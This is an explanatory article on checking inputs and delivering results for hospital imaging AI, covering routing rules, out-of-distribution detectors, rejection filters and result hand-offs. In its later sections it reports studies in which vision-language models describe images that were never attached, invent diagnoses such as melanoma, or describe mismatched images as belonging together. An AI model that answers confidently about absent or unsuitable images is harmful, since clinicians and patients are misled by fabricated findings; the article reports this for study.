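Suppose a hospital uses the typical rule for a bleeding-detection tool, which sends it only scans labelled as head CTs without contrast. The tool will never analyse a head CT whose body-part field is empty. If head CTs lacked a body-part label as often as the average series in Erlangen, the rule would skip 240 of every 1,000. The radiologist would still read those scans, but the tool could not move any of them up the queue.

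The hospital could loosen the rule to accept scans with an empty field. The tool would then receive the missing head CTs, but also any chest, knee or abdominal CT whose field is empty. The hospital could also accept more words, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date. In Erlangen, 19% of series had the label "head" and 9% had "brain", so a rule for an MRI tool would probably need both.

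People have to write these rules largely by hand. DICOM describes images in detail, but *On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (2025) notes that it provides no way to describe an algorithm's inputs and outputs without running the algorithm, so the hospital must rely on the manufacturer's documents. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers often do not publish the intended-use statement, which can lead hospitals to misuse a tool.

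A full set of rules can be long. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's breast screening AI in England's health service. The AI needs the four standard X-ray views. The study excluded women with missing or extra views, breast implants or images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. It also excluded any examination that the first human reader had sent back for a technical repeat. A program can count the views and pixels from the file, but the last exclusion depends on a person having already looked at the images.

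The Montreal Heart Institute uses an open platform to send studies from its PACS to AI models. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that analyse coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. The platform checks the PACS about once a minute, uses the metadata to identify eligible studies and copies them to a local server. It then looks for a suitable series before running a model.

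Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the three models received 607 jobs from 413 studies, and 92 jobs (15.2%) failed, all because the study contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram. The first selection had let these studies through, but the second check stopped them before any model produced a result. The platform's worklist also shows why a model did not run, which helps clinicians avoid mistaking a missing result for a normal one.

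Some errors apparently got past both checks. Over 13 weeks, clinicians in Montreal rated 638 AI reports and cited the wrong series or side in 19 of their 140 negative ratings, or 3% of all ratings. The rate among all reports could be higher or lower, because clinicians rated only 14.9% of them and were more likely to review flagged or disputed cases. The category also covers two faults, since a report may name the wrong side even when the model received the correct image.

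A tool's description can be wrong, as can an image's. Kadoury and colleagues audited the models on their platform and found one whose information file listed the wrong modality. Their heart ultrasound models also lacked the component that sorts images by view, which is needed to send each view to the right model. None of these models had reached clinical use, but a routing rule based on a file that lists the wrong modality would send the wrong images even if every scan's metadata were correct.

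### Why the tool answers anyway

Many imaging tools are classifiers, which choose between fixed categories. The neural network calculates a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax often turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a category *i* with score *z*, the formula is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each category's score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the categories.

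Suppose a chest X-ray tool has two categories, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Someone sends it a knee X-ray, and the network produces a score of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia". Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the tool reports the probability of pneumonia as 7.39 out of 8.39, or 88%. It does this because it has no category for images that aren't of the chest.

The percentages also don't show how well the image fits either category. Scores of −5 and −7 would give the same 88% and 12%, because only the difference between the two scores matters. An image can therefore match both categories badly and still get a high percentage for one of them, so a high percentage is not evidence that the image was suitable.

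A radiologist would probably dismiss a false alarm on a knee at once. If the scores were the other way round, the tool would report "no pneumonia", which is true of a knee and would look like any other normal result. The mistake would matter most if the patient's chest X-ray was in the same study and the tool had analysed the knee instead.

Developers can add a category for unsuitable images. If the chest tool had a third option, "not a chest image", and the knee image scored 3 for it, that option would get 71% and pneumonia would fall to 26%. Filice and Frantz's classifier, which reads the side from X-rays, has a third answer for images with no legible marker. It correctly gave that answer for 38 of 46 such images. It assigned a side to the other eight, always with less than 83% confidence, so a stricter cut-off would have stopped them all.

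An extra category only helps with the kinds of image included in its training. In this classifier, the "unknown" images were X-rays of limbs with missing or unreadable markers, so there is little reason to expect the same category to catch a head CT. The classifier also made some mistakes on X-rays of the right kind. Filice and Frantz thought that radiographers' initials on a marker had led to errors, as had metal implants that looked as dense as lead.

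A vision-language model outputs free text, so it can state that an image is unsuitable, but its judgment is not necessarily reliable. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested such models on CT series with missing parts, sometimes with metadata that falsely described the series as complete. The models' decisions changed depending on how they received the images and metadata.

### Suitable-looking images from unfamiliar scanners and patients

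Out-of-distribution inputs are images unlike those on which the model was trained. Anyone who looks at a knee X-ray can see that it does not belong in a chest tool, but a good-quality chest X-ray from a scanner or patient group missing from the training data is much harder to spot.

A tool's intended use may not match the range of scans it was trained on. If a tool is authorised for patients aged 22 and above, a head CT of a 21-year-old is outside the authorisation but may look much like the training scans. A 60-year-old's scan from a new machine can fall within the authorisation and still look unlike anything in the training data. Checking the intended use is necessary, but it will not catch scans like the 60-year-old's.

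Imaging algorithms often perform worse on data from outside their original source. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 algorithms (81%) did worse on such data, and 24% of the 86 did substantially worse. The review covered many kinds of algorithm, so its results can't be used to predict how a particular product will perform at a particular hospital.

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's breast screening AI on past mammograms (breast X-rays) from 115,973 women. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine for further tests, and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. Kelly and colleagues treat the gap as the result of a shift in the images, though the women may have differed too.

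The researchers then ran the AI at 12 screening sites in London, without letting its answers affect care. The trial began in late 2023, but the AI's thresholds came from images taken around 2016. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers changed the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

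The AI could still tell cancer from normal tissue as well as before. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, its accuracy was 0.98 on both the old images and the new ones. But the scores it gave to images had drifted upwards, so the old threshold flagged too many healthy women. Newer machines were one likely reason, and the paper also cites differences in the women screened. A new threshold can correct this kind of problem if someone notices the change.

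Even an update to an existing machine may change an AI tool's results. Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI recalled about four times as many women after an update to image-processing software. The change in the images was hardly visible to the human eye, so a radiologist checking image quality would have had little chance of spotting the cause. Recalls returned to normal after the threshold was adjusted.

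Such differences are widespread. Mackenzie and colleagues audited the settings of 498 UK mammography systems and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard radiation dose. The audit used images of a test object and did not run any AI, so it shows how much the inputs vary but not how much this variation reduces AI accuracy.

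Changing the detection threshold cannot restore detail that the image lacks. Soliman ran a publicly available lung-nodule detector on 21 CT scans, then blended neighbouring slices to imitate a thicker series. Sensitivity fell from 45.2% to 26.2% with 5-millimetre slices, and the detector did worse on the thick slices at every threshold tested. The experiment was small and the detector did poorly even on the original scans, so the figures may not apply to commercial tools. But the result illustrates why sending the wrong series matters, even if it shows the right patient and body part.

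The image can also change on its way into the model. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch, a common software library for machine learning, processed the same images differently, which led to inconsistent results. The group now sends ten test examinations with each model so that a hospital can check that it gets the expected answers.

Patients unlike those in a tool's training data are harder to detect from the scanner settings. An infant's chest X-ray normally shows a large thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, and a similar shadow in an adult could suggest a tumour. A tool trained only on adults has had no examples from which to learn the difference. The hospital can tell from the tool's age limit that the manufacturer has not established its accuracy in children, but not how far accuracy would fall.

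Accuracy can also vary among adults who all seem suitable. One of the Montreal models, DeepRV, uses coronary angiograms to judge how well the right side of the heart pumps. Kadoury and colleagues report a score of 0.80 on the separation scale at the hospital where it was developed and 0.75 at a hospital in San Francisco. For patients having a severe type of heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery, the score was 0.55, barely better than chance. A prospective test in 82 patients with severe heart attacks gave 0.83, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A routing rule that checked only modality, body part and view would send all these patients' images to the model, because all three would be correct.

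## Can software check the input instead of a person?

Software can do part of this check. It can quickly and consistently confirm that a file holds a readable image of the expected kind, but it is poor at telling whether the image belongs to the right patient or suits the doctor's question. The four main kinds of automatic check each use different evidence.

| Check | What it examines | What it catches | What it misses |
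|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata rule | DICOM fields | Wrong modality, age group or slice thickness, if the fields are correct | An abdominal X-ray labelled "chest" |
| Image-type classifier | Pixels | A knee X-ray, or a side-on view, sent to a tool for frontal chest images | A chest X-ray of the wrong patient |
| Image-quality gate | Pixels | Blank, noisy or badly blurred images | A sharp image of the wrong body part |
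| Out-of-distribution detector | The numbers an AI model computes from the image | Images unlike the training data, including kinds nobody expected | A wrong image that looks ordinary |

Metadata rules are the cheapest of these software checks, and staff can see exactly why a study failed, but they are only as reliable as the labels they use.

A classifier that recognises the modality, body part or view from the pixels can catch a mislabelled X-ray. Such classifiers tend to work better on the kinds of images they were trained on than on others. Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, trained two small models to check whether two brain scans of the same person line up. They could match or beat the largest commercial models on their training task, but did much worse when the scan type or the way of displaying the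 images changed.

More general software can also confuse left and right. On a standard display, the right side of the patient's chest appears on the left of the picture. *MedGround* (2026) used a vision-language model to check statements about chest X-rays and found that the model rejected valid statements that mentioned a side. When the instructions explained the display convention, the pass rate rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

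Quality gates can be very simple. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) detected blank and noisy images from three statistics, including how much the grey levels vary across the picture, and missed almost none. Blur is harder to judge because the acceptable amount depends on the purpose. A chest X-ray too blurred to show a small nodule can still show a large collection of fluid.

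### How a detector scores an unfamiliar image

Many out-of-distribution detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. The standard version, as *MahaVar* (2026) describes it, needs no retraining of the AI model. It works in four steps:

1. Developers run the training images through the model and record the features of each one, meaning the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final scores.
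2. For each category *c*, such as "pneumonia", they calculate the average features, *μ*. They also calculate a table, *Σ*, of how much the features vary and which ones vary together.
3. When a new image arrives with features *f*, the software measures its distance from every category and keeps the smallest distance as the score, *s*.
4. The software rejects the image if *s* is above a threshold.

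The formula for the score is:

$$s = \min_c \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose a model has one category and two features, which vary independently. In the training images, the first feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new image with features 14 and 4 is two standard deviations from the first average and matches the second, so it scores 2. An image with features 10 and 6 matches the first average but is four standard deviations from the second, so it scores 4.

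Developers often set the threshold so that a fixed share of suitable images passes, say 95%. If 95% of suitable images score below 2.5, the software accepts the first image and rejects the second. It rejects the second, even though that image is nearer to the average in raw numbers (2 units away instead of 4), because the image differs in a feature that hardly ever varies.

The threshold can also be chosen to limit the errors that matter most. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) looked for abnormal tissue on slides from preclinical safety studies. The researchers set a limit of 0.25% on missed abnormalities in their validation data, then chose the setting with the fewest false alarms. The best detector then missed 0.16%, while the competing methods all passed too many abnormal samples as healthy. To set a threshold this way, a hospital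 would need a good collection of unsuitable scans, which few are likely to have.

The method works better with some AI models than with others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 models on everyday photographs and found large differences in performance, which it reduced by scaling each image's features to the same overall length. For medical images, *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small network to reconstruct the features of familiar images, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to whatever the network fails to reconstruct. In tests on three modalities, this beat the established detectors it was compared with.

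A high score shows that an image is unusual, not that it is unsuitable. A rare tumour or a metal implant can raise the score of a scan that the hospital wants someone to read. A normal chest X-ray from the wrong patient would probably score low.

### Who handles the rejected studies

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 studies through a filter, and 100 of them are unsuitable. The filter catches 90% of the unsuitable studies and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest.

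| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter cuts the share of unsuitable studies reaching the AI tool from 1% to about 0.1%. But only 90 of its 288 rejections (31%) are correct, and someone has to deal with all 288. At five minutes each, that takes 24 hours, more than 16 of them spent on suitable studies. If the threshold passed only 95% of suitable studies, the filter would wrongly reject 495 of them, and about 15% of its rejections would be correct.

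Rejecting a scan does little harm where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, because the radiologist just reads it without the AI result. It can do the patient considerable harm if there is no specialist on site.

The best-known example is a Google tool used in clinics in Thailand, which examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes at the back of the eye. Nurses had been sending the photographs to eye specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply, and the tool was meant to give an answer within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*. In the first six months, the tool rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because they did not meet its quality standard.

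Many of the photographs were poor because staff could not darken the room enough for the patients' pupils to widen. The tool directed patients with a rejected photograph to a specialist, which could mean a journey and another day off work. The rejections frustrated nurses, especially when they could see no disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking it. The rejections may well have been correct, but the clinics had no good way to fix the images and no specialist nearby to look at them.

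*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on a deep learning tool used to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The tool found 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who also read the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Even so, 31.5% of patients needed a referral, for eye disease, poor eyesight or an image that the tool could not grade. Accurate software of this kind can therefore still depend on specialists to see the patients it cannot assess, including in screening without a human reader.

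### Vision-language models as checkers

A hospital could in principle replace all these separate filters with a vision-language model and ask it whether an image is suitable. *MedObvious*, a benchmark published in March 2026 by Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, tested 17 such models on 1,880 simple tasks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine images. In 1,175 tasks, one image does not belong, for instance because it is upside down or shows another body part. In the other 705, all the images are consistent, and the right answer is that nothing is wrong.

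The best model averaged 63.2%, and the human expert 88.4%. The table gives the expert's results and those of five of the models.

| | Correct when one image did not belong | Correct when all were consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
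| GPT-5 nano | 73.1% | 14.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% | 44.0% |

False alarms were the main problem. Qwen3-VL-8B reported a fault in almost every consistent grid. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model overall, did so in 39% of them. A filter with that false-alarm rate would reject about 3,900 of the 9,900 suitable studies in the example above.

The wording of the task also affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right description of the odd image from a list 75.3% of the time, but wrote a correct description of its own only 29.7% of the time. It scored 84% on tasks involving the wrong body part or view, which are the closest to a routing check, and about 50% on grids of nine images.

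The benchmark is a limited guide to hospital use. The grids are artificial, and finding the odd image out is a different task from checking one study against its order. The models had no training on the task and saw no worked examples. Most were small or old by late 2026, and GPT-5 nano was the only GPT-5 model tested.

Stronger models can do much better, at least on a narrow question. Callaghan and colleagues asked 15 general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to judge whether an MRI scan lined up with the positron emission tomography (PET) scan it was laid over. PET maps a radioactive tracer in the body. The test had 52 aligned pairs and 52 that the researchers had misaligned on purpose with shifts or rotations. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got 87.5% right with no examples and 97.1% after seeing one aligned and one misaligned pair. All its mistakes were misaligned pairs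 that it judged to be aligned.

The result depended on how the researchers presented the images. When they overlaid outlines of brain structures from the MRI onto the PET scan and gave no examples, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol, only two months older, scored 50% in that setting, no better than guessing. A hospital that used such a model as a check would have to test it with its own images and instructions, and retest it after each new version.

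Newer models can also make mistakes when two inputs do not match. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. Each X-ray had one photograph with a sign of the same disease and one with a similar-looking but mostly harmless feature, such as acne instead of chickenpox blisters. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 to describe the X-ray and the photograph in each pair.

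The models reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there in 25% to 37.5% of cases when they saw the harmless photographs alone, and in 45% to 57.5% when they saw the same photographs beside the X-rays. Only Gemini 4 Argon's rise could have been due to chance. The invented findings tended to match the X-ray. For example, GPT-6 Astra noted that yellow nail polish made the nails in one photograph hard to assess, but when it also saw an X-ray that suggested yellow nail syndrome, it described the nails as thickened and discoloured.

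The mismatched images could have come from one patient with two conditions, so the images alone gave no grounds for rejecting them. Still, the experiment suggests that relying on these models to detect a mix-up is risky. If two images from different patients end up in one study, a model may describe them as if they belonged together.

### Answers about images that were never there

The most basic input check is whether an image is present. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without attaching any. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, the answers were heavily skewed towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. A failed upload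 could therefore produce an alarming report that gives no sign the image was missing.

A model can score well on questions about medical images without receiving the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to guess from the wording of the questions.

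Later models refuse more often, though not all of them do. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached when it was not, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and required the answer in a fixed form with a field for the diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only six. In one of the six, a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude gave melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. When Vohra changed the words to "skin lesion", it declined all 100 times.

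In 62 of those 94 answers, Claude named a disease in the diagnosis field but wrote in its explanation that the image was missing. A doctor reading the explanation would notice the problem, but the warning would be lost if a hospital system copied only the diagnosis field into the record. Missing images are easy to catch, because an ordinary program can check that the file exists and contains a picture before the model runs.

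A real image of the wrong patient is harder for software to catch. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) kept the written history and swapped the X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The swap made little difference to most models' accuracy. MedGemma's fell only from 76% to 72%, so its answers must have depended mainly on the text. A model that hardly uses the image is unlikely to detect that it belongs to another patient.

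Poor image quality causes similar trouble. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images, and MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them. Asking it to describe the image first raised the share it declined from 12% to 72%. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded retinal photographs until the model's performance broke down. At that point, MedGemma still answered 64.8% of the time when the problem was noise and 16% when it was blur. For skin images, it answered every time. The tool in Thailand had the opposite problem, rejecting a fifth of the images.

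### Making a model decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Models learn by reducing a penalty for wrong answers, called the loss. In theory, the difference between the best loss a model can reach without the image and the best it can reach with it is:

$$L_{\text{without image}} - L_{\text{with image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

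The right-hand side is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If the question almost determines the answer, this is close to zero, so a model that ignores the image incurs almost no penalty. Training sets also rarely contain blank or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to decline to answer when it receives one.

One remedy is to have the model classify the image before it answers. Miah and colleagues tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, or a wrong image of the same or a different kind. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the questions whose image was blank or wrong. When told to classify the image first, it answered about 15%. GPT-5.4's share fell from 97% to 24%, but several weaker models hardly improved.

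Another remedy is a separate program that decides whether the model may answer. After screening out blank images, the one that Miah and colleagues built compares the question with small patches of the image at each layer of a network trained to match pictures with text. It combines four measurements into a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,F + 0.25\,L + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,S$$

*F* is the final match between the image and the question, and *L* is the average match of the ten best patches in the later layers. *G* is how much the match improves from the early layers to the later ones, and *S* is how steadily it rises. If the score is below a threshold, the system does not answer.

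This program let through about 10% of the blank and wrong images and added less than 0.2 seconds per question. But when the wrong image was another patient's chest X-ray, the score distinguished it from the right one no better than chance, because both X-rays match a question about lungs roughly equally well.

Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained ten openly available models to decline questions about blank and wrong images. Before retraining, the models answered 45% to 88% of these questions as if the image were valid. Afterwards, they did so for 3% to 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate fell to 0.4% for blank images and 3.5% for wrong images of a different kind from the correct one, but was still 24.4% for wrong images of the same kind. The model also refused valid images 14.8% of the time, up from 2.6%. In the filter example, a rate of 14.8% would mean about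 1,470 wrongly rejected studies.

Adding more AI models may not solve the problem. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their first views instead of going back to the evidence. If one agent misreads the image, the others may build on its mistake.

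### Which checks need a person

Software is the better choice for checks that a rule can define. It can check every study for a missing or blank image, a gap between slices, the wrong modality or a patient outside the tool's age limit. A classifier can also check the body part and view if it works well on the hospital's own images. An out-of-distribution score is more useful for flagging a scan for a person to review than for rejecting it, since a sick patient's scan can be unusual too. On present evidence, a vision-language model should not be the only check.

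A person still has to check the patient's identity. The detectors are worst at catching a wrong image of the expected kind, which is what a hospital gets when a radiographer selects the wrong name. The radiographer and the radiologist remain the main safeguards against this error. A person may also have to determine which side of the body an X-ray shows if there is no visible marker.

Automatic checks can also miss that a scan is wrong for the clinical question. If a doctor suspects a blocked artery in the brain but orders a head CT without contrast, the scan can pass all four checks and still not show the artery properly. Someone who has spoken to the doctor or examined the patient is much more likely to realise that it is the wrong examination.

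A person also has to decide what to do with each rejected study. For a patient who is getting worse, a slightly blurred scan that a radiologist can read now may be better than a sharp one in 20 minutes, even if the AI tool cannot use the blurred one.

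## What can go wrong when the AI's result is handed back to clinicians?

A tool can give the right answer on a suitable image and still not help the patient. The answer has to pass through several systems and people before anyone acts on it, and any of them can lose, delay or misfile it. When the bleeding-detection tool flags the 74-year-old woman's head CT, a typical route has five hand-offs:

1. The model passes its answer to software that packages it as a file.
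2. That software sends the file to the PACS.
3. The PACS passes the file to the radiologist's screen.
4. The radiologist puts the finding in the report.
5. The report reaches the emergency doctor.

Suppose each hand-off works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one hand-off makes a failure at another no more or less likely. The share of results that get through is:

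$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

About 49 of every 1,000 results do not reach clinicians. Each hand-off loses only about ten, so none looks especially bad. To keep the total loss to ten, each hand-off would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

Real hand-offs are rarely independent, because they share servers and networks. In an extreme case, all five depend on one server that is down 1% of the time, and nothing else ever fails. Each hand-off still works 99% of the time, but the hospital loses only ten results in 1,000 because the same outage stops all five. However, those losses are clustered. Over 60 days, 1% is more than 14 hours, so the hospital could lose a whole night's results in a single outage.

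A shared cause of failure also makes backups less useful. Suppose the hospital sends each result to the PACS and to a specialist's phone, and each path fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both paths fail together once in 10,000 times. If both paths depend on the same server, they can fail together as often as once in 100 times.

One US health system ran software that measured liver fat on abdominal CTs from several hospitals. Over 60 days the software finished all 991 scans it accepted, but only 784 results (79%) reached the PACS and the reporting software. A log of finished jobs would not have shown the problem. Network faults stopped the other 207 results in batches, and these faults appeared when the server had run for more than a week without a restart. The team now restarts the server on a schedule.

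In Montreal, Kadoury and colleagues also counted completed jobs, so their total of 515 does not show how many results clinicians saw. The platform received about 260 angiogram studies a month in the summer of 2026. Clinicians consulted a result in roughly 110 procedures a month, up from 50 six months earlier. Many results therefore probably went unopened, even though the system had worked.

### Three meanings of no alert

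A scan without an alert can have one of three statuses, and each calls for a different response.

| Status | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | The model analysed the image and its score was below the threshold | Read the scan as usual |
| Not processed | The model never ran, or did not finish | Send the scan again, or read it without the AI |
| Rejected as unsuitable | The image may have a fault, or may be the wrong kind | Check the image, then repeat it, choose another series or read it without the AI |

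Return to the example of 1,000 head CTs, 50 of them with bleeding, and a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. This time the tool analyses only 800 scans, rejects 100 and never receives the other 100. If bleeding is equally common in all three groups, the scans without an alert break down as follows:

| | Scans with no alert | With bleeding | Share with bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
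| No finding | 726 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Not processed | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Rejected as unsuitable | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Total | 926 | 14 | 1.5% |

If all three groups look the same on screen, a doctor may assume that the tool found nothing on any of the 926 scans. For 200 of those patients, the chance of a bleed is about nine times what the doctor thinks. The hospital also gets alerts for only 36 of its 50 bleeds, so the tool's sensitivity is 72% in practice, compared with the advertised 90%. The rejected group could have a higher rate of bleeds than the table shows, since a confused patient with a bleed may find it hard to keep still.

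A radiologist who reads every scan can still find the 14 bleeds, but a specialist who sees only the alerts on a phone is more likely to miss them.

The liver-fat software shows how common missing results can be. Of 3,178 scans that seemed eligible from their billing codes, 481 never reached the AI server, and the server rejected 1,706 for technical reasons such as slice thickness. Including the 207 lost results, three quarters of the scans had no AI result in the PACS. The harm was probably small because the hospitals had deliberately chosen a tool that radiologists did not depend on, but the same losses would matter far more in a stroke service.

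Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes profiles, which are detailed instructions for using standards such as DICOM. Under its profile *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a tool that looks for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) and finds none should store that as a result, so that the radiologist can tell a negative result from an analysis that never happened.

IHE deliberately kept failures out of these result files. Its committee did not want a patient's X-ray study to include a message that a pneumonia tool hadn't run because it only works on CT. That information belongs in a separate system for managing processing tasks, which IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) covers. Task records usually disappear soon after the task ends, so the radiologist's viewer has to fetch the status in time or another system has to save it. A hospital that adopts only the results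 profile could display "no finding" properly but show nothing when an analysis failed or never started.

The Montreal platform described by Kadoury and colleagues has a more useful display. It shows skipped scans, such as those with an unsupported view, separately from failures, such as the server running out of memory, and links each to the technical log. This helps staff decide whether to resend a scan, which may work after a memory failure but not if the view is unsupported.

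### Late and misfiled results

AI results often come back quickly, but some take much longer than average. The liver-fat software returned results in 2.8 minutes on average and in less than five minutes for 94.9% of scans, but the slowest took 46.5 minutes. In Montreal, clinicians cited delay in 14 of their 140 negative ratings.

A radiologist may not know whether a result is on its way. *AI Interest Group for Imaging (AIGI) Task Force*, by contextflow, a company that sells imaging AI, describes radiologists who send images to an AI tool and get no indication of when the result will reach the PACS. They must either wait or start on the next patient. The task force proposes a status query through the workflow profile.

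If the radiologist signs the report before the AI's result arrives, the result may go unseen. IHE left this case to local policy, noting that a PACS may or may not alert anyone when new material is added to a study. Suppose the woman's report describes no bleeding and the AI then flags a bleed. Somebody has to look at the scan again, correct the report if necessary and phone the emergency doctor, who may already have acted on the original report. A hospital could limit alerts about late results to those that contradict the signed report, so that radiologists don't get one for every late negative result.

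A result can also end up in the wrong study. The software that packages the result must fill in the patient and study details, and IHE lets it take them from either the original images or the processing task. If a radiographer picks the wrong patient and staff correct the name in the PACS while the AI is still running, the result could come back with the old name and go into the other patient's record. The software should compare the result's identifiers with the current study before filing it, and hold the result back if they don't match.

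### When the viewer cannot use the result

Some vendors return results as screenshots or PDFs, which a person can read but other software can't reliably extract findings from. According to Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics*, a radiologist who receives a lung-nodule measurement this way has to dictate it into the report, which is slow and error-prone. With a structured result, the reporting software can insert the number automatically. This avoids transcription errors but makes it easier for an incorrect measurement to enter the report without anyone looking at it.

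Structured results can be displayed as the opposite of what was recorded. One older method of recording a negative finding names the disease on one line and states that it is absent on the next. A viewer that skips the second line would turn "no pulmonary embolism" into "pulmonary embolism". IHE chose a single line stating that the disease is not suspected, so a viewer that cannot process the line loses the result instead of reversing it.

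Too many results can also hide an important one. In an IHE example, a chest CT with eight nodules could produce 43 separate items. IHE's profile lets software arrange them in a tree, so that the radiologist first sees an overall score for the nodules and a finding of pneumonia, and opens the details as needed. Some viewers may hide results below a confidence threshold, so a blank space could also mean that a result fell below it.

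These standards only help if every product that handles the result supports them. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists seven profiles for a complete AI-assisted reporting workflow. IHE published its profiles for AI results and workflow as trial versions. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value*, specialists say many new AI products don't support radiology's established standards, often because their makers are new to medicine. Buyers can ask for a demonstration with their own PACS and viewer that includes a negative result and a failed job.

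### Results that reach others before the radiologist

Some systems send the AI's finding straight to the treating team. *Radiology AI in Practice*, a demonstration script from the health technology association HIMSS, describes an AI model detecting a stroke on a portable MRI scan. As soon as the result arrives, software alerts the people assigned to the patient's electronic record.

Early alerts can save time in urgent cases, but some will be wrong. In Montreal, DeepRV, which checks for poor pumping by the right side of the heart, had a positive predictive value of 27.7%, so almost three in four of its abnormal results were false alarms. Kadoury and colleagues therefore consider it better for ruling out a problem than for confirming one. An abnormal result leads to a heart ultrasound, and nothing happens without a clinician's review.

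IHE calls sending unreviewed stroke or embolism results directly to a specialist "potentially risky, or against policy" and gives no instructions for it. Its later profile, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), suggests that a PACS could hide unreviewed results from users outside the department that produced the images, perhaps with exceptions for emergencies. IHE again leaves the decision to the hospital.

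It makes sense to decide separately for each tool whether clinicians see the AI's result before the radiologist's report. A specialist who receives a stroke alert can open the images at once and speak to the radiologist, and a short delay could harm the patient. With a lung nodule, a family doctor gains little from seeing the AI's result an hour before the report, and may alarm the patient over a false finding.

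### What happens to a rejected result

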